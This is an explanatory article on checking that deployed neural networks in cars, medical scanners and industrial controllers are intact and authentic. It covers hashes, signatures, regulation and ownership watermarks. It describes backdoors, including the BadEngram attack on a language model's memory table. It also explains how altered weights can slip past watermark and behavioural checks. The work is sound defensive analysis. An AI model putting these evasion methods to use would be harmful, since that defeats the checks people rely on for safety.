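# Integrity and Authentication of Deployed Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Systems

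## What does it mean for a deployed neural network to be intact and authentic?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned from examples and only slightly on rules that a programmer wrote. Manufacturers build such networks into driver-assistance systems, medical scanners and industrial controllers. Someone tests and approves one exact version of the network, which then passes through file converters, compression tools, update servers and memory chips before it runs. At each of those points, a person or a hardware fault can change some of the numbers. The changed network usually still loads and returns answers of the expected kind, so the change goes unnoticed unless someone checks.

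A network is intact if it is the approved version or differs from it only in ways the responsible party has accepted. It is authentic if it comes from the party named as its source. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) treats integrity and authenticity as paramount in safety-critical work, where users and maintainers should be able to make sure that the model they receive is the original or intended one.

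### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The computation graph is the ordered list of all these operations. Training sets the weights, while the designer usually chooses the graph.

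A network small enough to work out by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which might be readings from two sensors in a car. Between input and output lie two "hidden" ReLU neurons, one with incoming weights (1, 2) and one with incoming weights (3, −1). Their outgoing weights are 2 and −1:

h₁ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 2·x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(3·x₁ − 1·x₂)

score = 2·h₁ − 1·h₂

The car brakes if the score is positive. For the input (1, 1), the hidden values are 3 and 2, the score is 2·3 − 1·2 = 4, and the car brakes. For (1, 0), the hidden values are 1 and 3, the score is −1, and the car drives on. As long as neither input is negative, the six weights make the car brake when x₂ is more than a fifth of x₁. This policy is not written in the list of weights and has to be derived from them. A network with millions of weights cannot be summarized this simply, and a person who opens its file has little hope of spotting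 one wrong number.

The specification of ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open file format for neural networks, illustrates what a network file contains. The graph is a list of nodes, each calling one operator (such as multiplication, addition or ReLU), sorted so that every node comes after the nodes whose results it uses. The weights are in a separate list of named arrays. The file also lists the operator sets it uses and their version numbers. It can include the producer's name, documentation and free-form metadata, none of which affects the calculation.

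For the braking network, the weight arrays would hold six numbers. The braking rule might be another node in the graph, or it might sit outside the file in the car's ordinary software, along with the code that scales the sensor readings. The approved version has to include all of this, including the weights, graph, preprocessing and settings, because a check on one part doesn't detect changes to the others. *BadEngram* (2026) describes an attack on language models that draw on a separate memory table. The attack altered six arrays that feed the table's contents into the network but left the table unchanged, so a check on the table alone would have passed.

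### From training to execution

Developers train a neural network, then end training by freezing its weights. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* uses "developers" broadly, for any business or individual responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system. The weights change constantly during training, and *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers defences against backdoors and covert loyalties in AI models, points out that there is no stable reference to compare a model with during this phase. Once the weights are frozen, the network is a fixed function, and under the ONNX specification the same input should give the same output unless the graph contains a random-number operator.

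An engineer then exports the frozen network from the training software into an exchange format such as ONNX. The ONNX project describes its aim as interoperability between frameworks, tools and hardware as models move from research to production. The people who trained the network therefore often hand it over to others at export.

Chips in cars and scanners have limited memory, so the developer often compresses the network, or the supplier does so when fitting it into the product. A supplier who does this also counts as a developer under the UK definition, which includes adapting a model. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which can change nearly every weight, and pruning removes weights that contribute little. If the testers approved the network before compression, the product runs a network they never tested. The testers then have to test the compressed network, or the responsible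 party has to accept the compression explicitly.

The finished model file moves from a release server to storage in a vehicle, a hospital or a cloud data centre. Release engineers, cloud providers and the operator's technicians may be able to access it along the way. *AI Integrity* recommends that several people authorise a deployment and that someone independent confirm that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Logs should record who approved the deployment, what testing took place and the intended behaviour. According to TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice*, the UK code asks developers to publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of a file) for the model components they make available to others.

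When the device starts, its runtime (the software that executes networks) loads the file into memory. ONNX allows the runtime to interpret the graph, translate it into machine code or map it onto special hardware, and to hold the model in memory in a different form from the file. The bytes in memory can therefore differ from those in the file even when nothing is wrong. If a file lists an array of weights both as a stored value and as an input to the graph, the stored value is only a default, and a runtime may let the calling program replace it. The file would then pass any check even though the device was running different weights. Developers can prevent this by listing constants only among the stored values, as the specification advises.

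During execution, the chip repeatedly fetches the weights from memory. The driver or hospital using the device normally cannot see them. *SILK* (2026), a design for checking weights as they are fetched, is motivated by the fact that authenticating a model at load time does not guarantee its integrity afterwards. An attacker who can write to the memory can change the weights after they are checked and before they are used.

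### Integrity, authenticity and authorised change

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists about two dozen definitions of *integrity*. A few require that received data not be altered at all, but many more prohibit only unauthorised alteration. One older definition requires that data be "modified only in a specified and authorized manner". It suits neural networks best, because their makers update, compress and retrain them.

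Whether a change to a network is authorised depends on who approved it, which cannot be determined from the network's parameters alone. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) lists compression, along with backdoors, among the unexpected alterations that a check should reveal. But a manufacturer may legitimately compress its own network, then test and approve the result. Manufacturers therefore need a record of approved changes as well as a way to detect changes.

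The core of NIST's *authenticity* entry is that the data originated from its purported source. A genuine network corrupted by a memory fault still comes from its maker but is no longer intact, and a file from an impostor can arrive unaltered without being authentic. However, the definition of integrity in US federal law, which many NIST publications repeat, includes authenticity. An ownership watermark, a mark built to survive modification so that a maker can prove authorship, can at most help establish a network's source, not whether it is intact.

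Vehicle engineers may know the term "integrity" from satellite navigation, where it measures how far a user can trust the position data to be correct and includes timely warnings when the data should not be used. The integrity of a neural network does not imply that its answers are correct or that users will be warned when they should not rely on them.

### What an intact network can still get wrong

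A network's weights can be secret without having integrity. *Tessera* (2026), a design for streaming encrypted weights into the chips of small devices, uses a standard encryption mode that combines each bit of data with one bit of a secret keystream. An attacker who flips a bit of the encrypted data in memory therefore flips the same bit of the decrypted weight, without needing the key. The paper calls this a security-critical gap, since the weights stay confidential but the corruption goes undetected.

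Accuracy is also separate from integrity. The braking network does not brake for (1, 0). If that input stands for a child in the road, the network is wrong even though all six of its weights are exactly as approved. Testing before release has to find that error, because the approved version has the same error and a later comparison with it would show no difference.

Integrity also does not protect against misleading inputs. At (1, 0.25), the score is 0.25 and the car brakes. If someone puts a sticker on an object that shifts the second reading to 0.15, the score falls to −0.25 and the car drives on. An integrity check would not detect this attack because the network is unchanged.

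The most awkward case is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Robinette and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels any picture containing a certain sticker "rabbit" and otherwise works normally. Gao and colleagues cite BadNets, an attack that made a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign with high confidence when the image contained a trigger. An attacker who tampers with the training data can put such behaviour into the weights before anyone tests them. Ordinary test images do not contain the trigger, so the network passes its tests and is approved with the backdoor in place. Every later integrity check also passes, because the weights have not changed since approval.

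Integrity authentication, as NIST defines it, provides assurance that data has not changed since somebody created an authentication code or signature for it. The assurance does not cover what was in the data before then. *BadEngram* notes the same limit for its signed list of approved files, which does not detect malicious content that the producer has signed.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

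A cryptographic hash function turns a file of almost any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) specifies functions with digests of 160 to 512 bits. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the digest, and it is computationally infeasible to find two files with the same digest or to construct a file that has a given digest. A manufacturer can therefore record the digest of the approved file, and a device can compute the digest of its own copy and compare the two. Because computing a hash requires no secret, an attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded digest can pass this check, so the recorded digest must be stored where the attacker cannot change it.

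A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the data, and the receiver recomputes it and compares the two. *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024) specifies the most familiar construction for NIST. HMAC hashes the key with the data, then hashes the key with the first result, mixing a different fixed pattern into the key each time. A matching tag shows that someone who knows the key made it for exactly this data, but it cannot show an outsider which of the two parties did. Because making and verifying a tag use the same key, a device that can verify tags can also produce them. If a manufacturer puts one key into a whole fleet, a thief who extracts it from a single car can forge tags for all the others. NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC* page lists HMAC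 and two other approved constructions, KMAC and CMAC.

A digital signature removes the need for a shared secret. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer hashes the data and feeds the digest and the private key into the signature algorithm, and anyone can then verify the result with the public key. The car needs only the public key, which cannot be used to forge signatures. A signature is also evidence that third parties can check, so an accident investigator could establish that a manufacturer signed a particular file. All of this depends on the private key staying secret. The choice of algorithm also matters for products with long service lives, because future quantum computers threaten the current schemes, according to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page. In August 2024, the US approved two standards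 designed to resist attacks by such computers.

Exact file comparison can flag harmless changes as tampering. Gao and colleagues note that editing a comment in a model file changes its digest but should not count as tampering, because the network's function stays the same. In ONNX files, documentation and metadata can also change freely, and the specification does not fix the order of the weight arrays, so two files can hold the same network and have different digests. A plain hash works well when a manufacturer controls the file from release to device and can forbid every change, comments included, but it works badly when other parties convert or repackage the file along the way.

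### White-box and black-box checks

Hashing also requires access to the model's file or memory, which some checkers don't have. Robinette and colleagues point out that customers of a hosted service have only black-box access, meaning they can observe inputs and outputs but not the weights. This rules out white-box checks, which inspect the weights directly. A remote party that can't read the weights can instead rely on hardware attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about what it has loaded.

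A white-box check of the braking network compares all six weights and detects a change in any of them, but only in the copy it reads, which may be the file on disk rather than the version in memory. A black-box check inputs (1, 1) and tests whether the score is 4. It covers the running copy, together with the preprocessing and settings, but many other sets of six weights also give 4 for that input. If the device reveals only the decision and not the score, every network with a positive score at (1, 1) passes.

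## Why does an altered network matter more in a safety-critical system?

A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or damage property. The European Union's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, similarly counts an AI component as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. A network that only makes a product more convenient does not count, unless a malfunction could hurt someone.

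If someone alters the network that controls a brake, the first sign may be a collision, whereas listeners can skip the odd suggestions from an altered network in a music app. The brake's manufacturer also has to show before release that the product is safe enough, and the evidence covers the network as tested, not an altered version.

### Safety evidence belongs to one version

Suppose testers run a pedestrian detector on 3 million independent scenes that resemble real traffic, and it misses nobody. If the true chance of a miss is p per scene, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3,000,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about one in a million. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the detector misses someone in at most one scene in a million.

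Test results apply only to the weights that processed the test scenes. If somebody changes the weights, the resulting network has not been tested on any scene. In an ordinary program, an engineer can often trace which functions depend on an edited line and retest only those. In most networks, a weight in an early layer contributes to nearly every output, so the engineer cannot limit retesting in this way.

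The braking network described earlier makes the car brake when x₂ exceeds a fifth of x₁. Suppose someone lowers the outgoing weight of the first hidden neuron from 2 to 1.5. As long as both hidden neurons are active, the score becomes

score = 1.5·(x₁ + 2·x₂) − (3·x₁ − x₂) = 4·x₂ − 1.5·x₁

and the car brakes only when x₂ exceeds three eighths of x₁. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) still lead to the approved decisions, which are to brake and to drive on. At (1, 0.3), however, the approved network has a score of 0.5 and brakes, while the altered one has a score of −0.3 and does not. A tester who tried (1, 0.3) before release recorded a correct decision that the car no longer makes.

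Small changes to a network often do little harm and leave most of the evidence valid, and engineers can sometimes prove this. For example, a neuron permutation leaves every output unchanged, and engineers can calculate limits on rounding errors. But they can only make such an argument about a change they know of. An unrecorded change voids the evidence even if the altered network is just as safe, because nobody has grounds for saying that it is.

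*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to declare its accuracy. If the weights in a hospital's scanner differ from those the manufacturer tested, the hospital cannot rely on the declared accuracy.

### The first symptom is often a wrong decision

Damage to an ordinary program often makes it crash, but a neural network with an altered weight keeps running, because a chip can multiply by 1.5 just as it can by 2. Monitoring the altered braking network for crashes, timeouts and malformed outputs therefore won't reveal the change.

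The altered car also behaves as approved except when x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.375 times x₁. If that happens once in 10,000 hours of driving, most owners will never encounter it, and the fault will show up as an accident somewhere in the fleet.

An attacker has good reason to keep a network's ordinary behaviour intact, because a visible failure would reveal the change without a watermark check. Robinette and colleagues account for this in their formal test for a fragile watermark, a mark built to break when the network changes. To pass, the mark must break while the modified network still does its normal task on clean inputs.

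### Failure rates for random faults do not cover an attacker

Safety engineers can estimate how often hardware faults lead to danger by multiplying three quantities:

rate of dangerous, undetected faults = λ · d · (1 − c)

Here λ is the rate of all faults, d is the share that is dangerous, and c is the share of dangerous faults that monitors detect. With one fault per million hours, d = 1% and c = 99% (figures chosen for illustration), there is one dangerous, undetected fault per 10 billion hours. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have one such fault about every 27 years.

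This calculation no longer holds when a person chooses the fault. An attacker picks a dangerous change, so d rises from 1% to nearly 100%. If the attacker knows how the monitor works, c can fall towards zero. λ no longer describes a physical process, because the frequency of attacks depends on who has access and what they want. A single altered update could also reach the whole fleet overnight, whereas random faults affect one car at a time.

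The difference between random errors and deliberate changes is greater when harm requires a combination of faults. A network with 10 million weights of 32 bits each occupies 320 million bits. If a harmful behaviour requires ten particular bits to flip, ten random flips will hit exactly those bits with a probability of about 1 in 3 × 10^78. An engineer estimating random memory errors can safely ignore this possibility, but an attacker who can write to the memory only needs to know the ten addresses.

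An altered network also makes redundancy less effective. If two control units each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if both load the same altered file, they make the same mistake on the same input, so a circuit that compares their outputs doesn't detect it.

Article 15 treats faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. One mentions redundancy and backup plans as ways to withstand errors and faults, and the other requires resilience against unauthorised people who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. A low fault rate is evidence only of resilience to faults.

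### An altered network in a car

In a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, for example, a neural network might identify objects in camera images while a radar measures distances, a monitor rejects implausible results, and a driver supervises.

If someone alters the camera network so that it misses pedestrians, the radar may still detect an obstacle. Whether the car brakes depends on how the designers combined the two. If either sensor can trigger the brake, the radar compensates for the altered network. If both must agree, perhaps to prevent false alarms, the altered network can block the brake on its own. And if a single network processes both sensors' readings, as in the six-weight example, the extra sensor provides no protection against a change to that network's weights.

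A plausibility monitor would reject a detection in which a pedestrian appears to jump ten metres between two images. It would therefore catch crude corruption of the weights, but not a consistent, believable error, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A map that lists stop signs might expose this error.

Fixed limits in ordinary software cap the harm an altered network can do, but they don't reveal the alteration. Suppose a separate rule forces the car to brake whenever x₂ exceeds half of x₁, whatever the network's score. The altered network already brakes at three eighths, so the rule never takes effect, and the readings between 0.2 and 0.375 remain unprotected. An attacker who knows the limit can degrade the network right up to it.

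An attentive driver may brake in time if an altered network makes an error. But *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance on industrial control from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. A driver at 100 km/h faces the same difficulty. Even a driver who brakes in time and prevents an accident cannot tell whether the network was altered or was always weak in that situation.

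### An altered network in an eye clinic

Robinette and colleagues' experiments included retinal photographs from a database made for evaluating the optic nerve. A clinic might use a network on such images to outline the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, a hollow at the disc's centre. A cup that is large relative to the disc is a warning sign of glaucoma, which damages the nerve.

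Suppose the clinic refers patients to a specialist when the cup is more than 0.6 times as tall as the disc. For one patient, the approved network measures the cup at 70 pixels and the disc at 100, so the clinic refers her. An altered network measures the same cup at 55 pixels, so the clinic sends her home.

The output would pass a plausibility check, since the cup lies inside the disc and 0.55 is a normal cup-to-disc ratio. Taking another photograph doesn't help if the same weights process it. Measuring eye pressure provides independent evidence and would catch some patients, but glaucoma also occurs at normal pressure.

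Human review helps if the reviewer sees the right images. A doctor who outlines every image before seeing the network's result would notice the gap between 0.70 and 0.55. If she sees only the patients the network refers, she will correct its false alarms but never see the patients it missed. Even a doctor who sees every image may rely on an outline that is already on the screen. CISA describes this risk for industrial operators, who can overlook critical information that an AI has missed if they rely on it too heavily.

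Referral statistics could reveal a large change. If a clinic sees 1,000 patients a month and normally refers 50, the monthly count varies randomly by about seven either way. A fall to 30 would stand out within a month. If the altered network missed only one in ten of the patients it should refer, the clinic would need about 16 months of records for the shortfall to stand out as clearly.

### What European law requires

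All of these safeguards check the network's answers, and none compares its weights with the approved version. Article 15 comes close to requiring this comparison but does not mention it. Its general rule on cybersecurity covers someone who exploits a vulnerability to change the weights in a delivered product, because this alters the system's outputs or performance. The article also lists vulnerabilities specific to AI: manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components "used in training", deceptive inputs, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. Replacing finished weights in the field is not listed separately, so a manufacturer has to derive the duty to check them from the general rule. That rule refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it is unclear whether it covers a manufacturer's own employees. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte,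 Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions more generally.

The European Union has postponed these duties. It delayed the rules on stand-alone systems mainly because technical standards were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). Even after the new dates, Article 15 will not apply directly to many safety-critical products.

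| High-risk network | Does Article 15 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone system, such as one in critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device | Yes, but the Commission may limit it where medical device law gives equivalent protection | 2 August 2028 |
| Industrial machinery | No. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
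| Car or aircraft | No. New vehicle and aviation rules must take the AI Act's requirements into account | Since 27 July 2026, whenever such rules are drafted |

If at least one unit of a type and model was on sale before the relevant date, the manufacturer can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, so manufacturers who rely on it have a legal reason to be able to prove which version they are selling. The wording leaves room for argument over whether changing a network's weights but not its structure counts as a significant design change.

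The amended Act also treats some systems that comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This provision is of little use for the car and the eye clinic, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and type-approved vehicles.

### What vehicle regulations require

For cars, the more immediate rules come from the United Nations. According to the software company itemis, UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system, and Regulation 156 requires a system for managing software updates. A manufacturer needs both systems for type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) took effect in January 2021 and covers updates made in the workshop as well as over the air.

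Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to keep a record of each software update. According to slides from the carmaker Stellantis (Zastrow, 2021), the record must include the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects any type-approval requirements, and confirmation that the manufacturer has verified and validated it. A manufacturer that sends out new network weights as a software update has to keep this record for them.

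The regulation also uses an identifier called the RXSWIN, which identifies the software configuration relevant to a type approval. The manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions belong to it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes amendments under which updating registered vehicles requires an RXSWIN for each type approval assessed during the update process, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for the system concerned. The manufacturer assigns the RXSWIN and does not calculate it from the network's weights, so changing a weight in a car's memory leaves the RXSWIN unchanged. An inspector who reads it learns only which version should be installed.

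The regulation's definition of "integrity validation data", in a copy hosted by Glama, is a better basis for checking weights. The term means a representation of digital data that allows comparisons to detect errors or changes, such as a checksum or hash value. Weights are digital data, so a hash of the weight file fits the definition, although it does not mention neural networks.

Carmakers often buy a camera and its network as one component from a supplier. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN experts were still discussing in May 2026 how far Regulations 155 and 156 should apply to components that receive their own approval. Carmakers can also use ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, but it is not itself law.

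### Medical devices and industrial control

US law treats medical devices similarly. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of internet-capable devices to plan for vulnerabilities, provide security updates and supply a list of software components. The section covers a neural network as part of the device's software, with no separate requirements for its weights.

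In December 2025, CISA and other agencies from the US and six allied countries published voluntary guidance on industrial control. It warns that people can manipulate "AI data, models, and deployment software" to cause wrong outcomes or bypass safety measures. This warning lists models separately from the software that runs them, but elsewhere the guidance classes AI systems as software and applies the same minimum requirements to their component lists as to those of any other program.

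CISA's most useful recommendation here is to maintain "a known good state or thresholds for safe behavior", so that operators know when to restore a system from backup. A stored copy of the approved weights could form part of a known good state. An operator who relies on behavioural thresholds instead might never notice a change like the one to the braking network, which stayed within its fixed limit. CISA also advises operators to keep refining models with new data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. After each refinement, the operator needs new test results and a new reference copy.

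### Evidence of tampering in real use

*DeepiSign* (2021) proposes a fragile watermark for image-recognition networks and argues that one is needed because networks in applications such as autonomous vehicles are vulnerable. Its laboratory experiments applied three kinds of manipulation to four pre-trained networks, using standard research collections of handwritten digits and photographs. Robinette and colleagues also modified research networks rather than products in service. These experiments show that people can alter networks in harmful ways, but they do not measure how often anyone does so to a working car or scanner.

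Accident reports are also a poor guide to that frequency. A car that hits a pedestrian because its weights were altered leaves the same wreckage as one whose approved network had a blind spot. An investigator who never compares the weights with the approved version will probably attribute the accident to a blind spot.

Logging the inputs and outputs of AI components, as CISA advises, would make it easier to tell whether an error was present at approval or came from a later change. An investigator could feed the logged input to the approved version and compare the new output with the logged one. If the approved version also fails to brake, the error was probably there at approval. If it brakes, something in the car differed from what the testers approved, and the investigator has a reason to read out the weights.

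## Why does an ownership watermark not show that a network is unaltered?

An investigator may find the manufacturer's ownership watermark intact in the weights of a car's neural network. This is evidence that the network derives from one the manufacturer made, but it does not show that the network is unaltered, because designers build these watermarks to survive alteration.

### What each test has to accept

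Call the original network N₀. Let D be the set of all networks that someone can make by modifying N₀, whether by retraining, pruning or editing single weights. Let A be the set that contains the approved version and its authorised changes. The two tests then have these tasks:

ownership test: accept a network if it is in D, and reject it if someone trained it independently

integrity test: accept a network if it is in A, and reject it otherwise

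Both tests should accept N₀ and reject a stranger's network. For every network that is in D but not in A, the ownership test should accept and the integrity test should reject. These networks include everything a saboteur or a memory fault can turn N₀ into. If a signed update replaces the network with one trained from scratch, the integrity test should accept the new network, while a test for the old ownership mark should reject it.

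No real watermark survives every modification, since a thief can always set all the weights to zero. Designers therefore aim only to ensure that nobody can remove the mark without ruining the network. An integrity check needs the mark's presence to show that the network is unchanged. Such a watermark can't show this, because an altered network that still works also still has the mark.

| | Ownership test | Integrity test |
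|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A thief, who wants the mark gone and the network working | A saboteur, who wants the network to behave differently and the check to pass |
| Verifier | A court or a trusted third party | The device, its operator or an inspector |
| Time of checking | After the owner suspects a theft | At installation, at every start and during operation |
| Missed detection | The owner loses a claim | An altered network stays in use and may injure someone |
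| False alarm | An innocent company faces an accusation of theft | A sound device stops or runs with reduced functions |

In *DNNShield*, Stang, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2024) assume a thief who can read and change every weight but doesn't have the original training data, because with the data he could train his own network. They want the mark to serve as legal evidence of copyright infringement. They note that an owner who reveals a secret key to prove a claim in public cannot rely on that key again. This limit may not matter to an owner who needs only one successful claim, but a car that checks its network at every start has to repeat the check thousands of times.

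Ownership and integrity checks also need different thresholds, because the two kinds of error have different consequences in each. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin propose a 256-bit mark and accept an ownership claim if at least 88.29% of the bits match, so about 30 may be wrong. They calculate that a forger has less than one chance in 2^128 of reaching this threshold, which protects innocent companies from false claims. The tolerance protects owners whose networks a thief has damaged. The same tolerance would be a mistake in an integrity check, because if all 256 bits were correct at approval, a single wrong bit proves that something has changed.

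### How Uchida's watermark works

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the scheme that most watermarks stored in weights follow. Its purpose was to protect the rights to shared models. At the time, developers were already publishing trained networks on websites, and the paper anticipated marketplaces for them.

The scheme hides T bits in one convolutional layer, which is a layer that slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across an image. The order of the filters is arbitrary, since an engineer can rearrange them and adjust the next layer to match. Uchida and colleagues therefore average the corresponding weights over all the filters, which gives M averaged weights, w₁ to w_M. (Rearranging the neurons of the preceding layer can still scramble the mark.)

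The owner then chooses a secret matrix X with T rows and M columns. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each averaged weight by the matching number in row j and adds up the products. The sum is called a projection, and only its sign matters:

bⱼ = 1 if Xⱼ₁·w₁ + Xⱼ₂·w₂ + … + Xⱼ_M·w_M ≥ 0, and bⱼ = 0 otherwise

Suppose the three averaged weights are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, and the row of the matrix is (1, 1, 1). The projection is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the bit is 1. If someone changes the last weight from 0.2 to 0.1, the projection falls to 0.2, but the bit is still 1.

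A new network would give random bits, so the owner has to train the desired ones into it. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is large when the network makes many errors. Uchida and colleagues add a second term to it:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λ·E_R(w)

E₀ is the ordinary loss for the network's task, E_R is large when the projections give the wrong bits, and λ sets the balance between them (0.01 in the experiments). To calculate E_R, the method first converts each projection z into a number y between 0 and 1:

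y = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

It then adds −log(y) if the owner wants a 1 and −log(1 − y) if the owner wants a 0. For a desired 1, a projection of 0.3 adds 0.55 to the loss, and a projection of 3 adds only 0.05. Training therefore keeps pushing the projection away from zero even after the bit is correct, which builds a margin against later changes. Training changes the weights but not the secret matrix.

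Uchida and colleagues put a 256-bit mark into a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. With random numbers in the secret matrix, the marked network misclassified 7.97% of the test images, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. They also tried adding the mark to a finished network without retraining it on its task. A mark strong enough to avoid bit errors raised the test error from 8.04% to 10.57%. A manufacturer of safety-critical products has another reason to embed the mark early, since adding it after approval changes the approved weights.

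The watermark survived every change it was designed to withstand. All 256 bits remained correct after further training on the same images and after retraining on a different image collection. The researchers then pruned the marked layer by setting its smallest weights to zero. Pruning 65% of the weights caused no bit errors, and pruning 80% caused two, which an error-correcting code could repair. This robustness is useful to an owner, but an operator who used the watermark as an integrity check would not have detected the removal of 65% of the layer's weights.

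### Changes that leave the mark intact

In the example with three weights, the last weight can take any value from −0.1 upwards without changing the bit. Multiplying all three weights by a thousand also leaves the bit unchanged, because this changes the size of the projection but not its sign.

Many changes do not affect the projections. The marked layer in Uchida and colleagues' experiment had 36,864 weights. Averaging over the 64 filters reduces them to 576 numbers, and the secret matrix reduces those to 256 projections. An attacker can therefore shift the layer's weights in at least 36,864 − 256 = 36,608 independent directions without changing any projection. For example, an attacker can add 5 to a weight in one filter and subtract 5 from the corresponding weight in another. The average is unchanged, but both filters now respond to different patterns. An attacker can also edit the weights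 in all the other layers freely, because they are not used to read the mark.

The braking network has six weights: 1, 2, 3, −1, 2 and −1. If its maker reads a one-bit watermark by projecting these weights onto a row of six ones, without averaging, the projection is 6 and the bit is 1. Lowering the first outgoing weight from 2 to 1.5 made the car drive on in situations where the approved network would brake, but it only reduces the projection to 5.5. The bit is still 1, so the watermark still supports the maker's ownership claim even though the network has been altered.

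A verifier could compare the projections with recorded values instead of checking only their signs. This would detect the change from 6 to 5.5 and most accidental damage to the marked layer. But an attacker who knew the secret matrix could change the weights only in the 36,608 directions that don't affect the projections, and one who didn't know it could alter a different layer. If the verifier can read the weights anyway, a cryptographic hash of all of them is simpler and would detect both attacks.

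### DNNShield's pruning tests

Uchida and colleagues' pruning results show how many watermark bits survived, but not how well the pruned networks still classified images. Stang and colleagues measured both for their own scheme, DNNShield.

DNNShield inserts extra layers whose numbers stay fixed during training. In one version, the extra layer multiplies each output of the preceding layer by its own number, chosen at random between −1 and 1. These numbers form the key, which can be public. Training adapts the ordinary weights to the key, so a thief cannot simply replace it with another. Putting random keys into a small image classifier reduced its accuracy from about 70% to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

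To claim ownership of a suspect network, the owner compares the network's key with the original using cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Identical keys have a similarity of 1, and the random keys in the experiment had similarities of about 0.

For the pruning test, the researchers trained a larger network, ResNet-18, on the same ten classes and then removed the smallest values from its weights and its key in steps of 5%. Before pruning, the network classified about 80% of its training images correctly. At 65% pruning, it correctly classified 29.5% of the training images and 27.76% of the test images, and the key's similarity was 0.85.

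Whether a similarity of 0.85 proves ownership depends on the threshold. Stang and colleagues suggest accepting a similarity above 0.8, so the pruned network passes, even though it gets nearly three out of four test images wrong. It would fail at a threshold of 0.9. They offer 0.8 only as a guideline, and a court could require a higher threshold.

The researchers rightly count this result as a success against theft, because a thief who tries to prune the key away ends up with a network too inaccurate to sell. That loss of accuracy does not deter a saboteur, who does not need to sell the network.

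An operator would probably notice a network this bad whatever the watermark showed, so smaller edits are more worrying. In the small classifier, replacing three values of the key reduced the accuracy from 69% to about 56%, while the similarity stayed above 0.99. The researchers also moved a network from traffic signs to ordinary photographs by replacing its last layer and training it for ten more rounds, and the similarity again stayed above 0.99.

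A stricter threshold would catch some of these edits, but only those that affect the key. In the small classifier, the key has about 3% as many numbers as the whole network. Stang and colleagues did not test pruning only the ordinary weights, because that does not change the key. A saboteur who edits only those weights therefore leaves the similarity at exactly 1.

### Robust, fragile and semi-fragile marks

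Engineers call ownership watermarks robust, to distinguish them from fragile watermarks. Research on fragile watermarks began in 2019, according to Gao and colleagues. Researchers test both kinds with much the same operations, such as retraining, pruning and quantisation. They judge a robust watermark by the largest modification it survives and a fragile one by the smallest that breaks it.

A semi-fragile mark tolerates some kinds of change and breaks under others. To illustrate all three designs with the three weights from Uchida's example, suppose the robust check accepts any projection of at least 0, the semi-fragile check accepts a projection within 0.25 of the approved value of 0.3, and the fragile check requires all three weights unchanged.

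| Weights | Projection | Robust | Semi-fragile | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 (approved) | 0.3 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 0.5, −0.25, 0.25 (rounded to quarters) | 0.5 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 0.4, −0.3, 0.4 (sabotaged slightly) | 0.5 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 0.4, −0.3, 0.8 (sabotaged heavily) | 0.9 | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The rounded network and the slightly sabotaged one have the same projection, so no tolerance on the projection can distinguish them. A semi-fragile mark has to measure a quantity that stays nearly constant under harmless operations but changes under attack.

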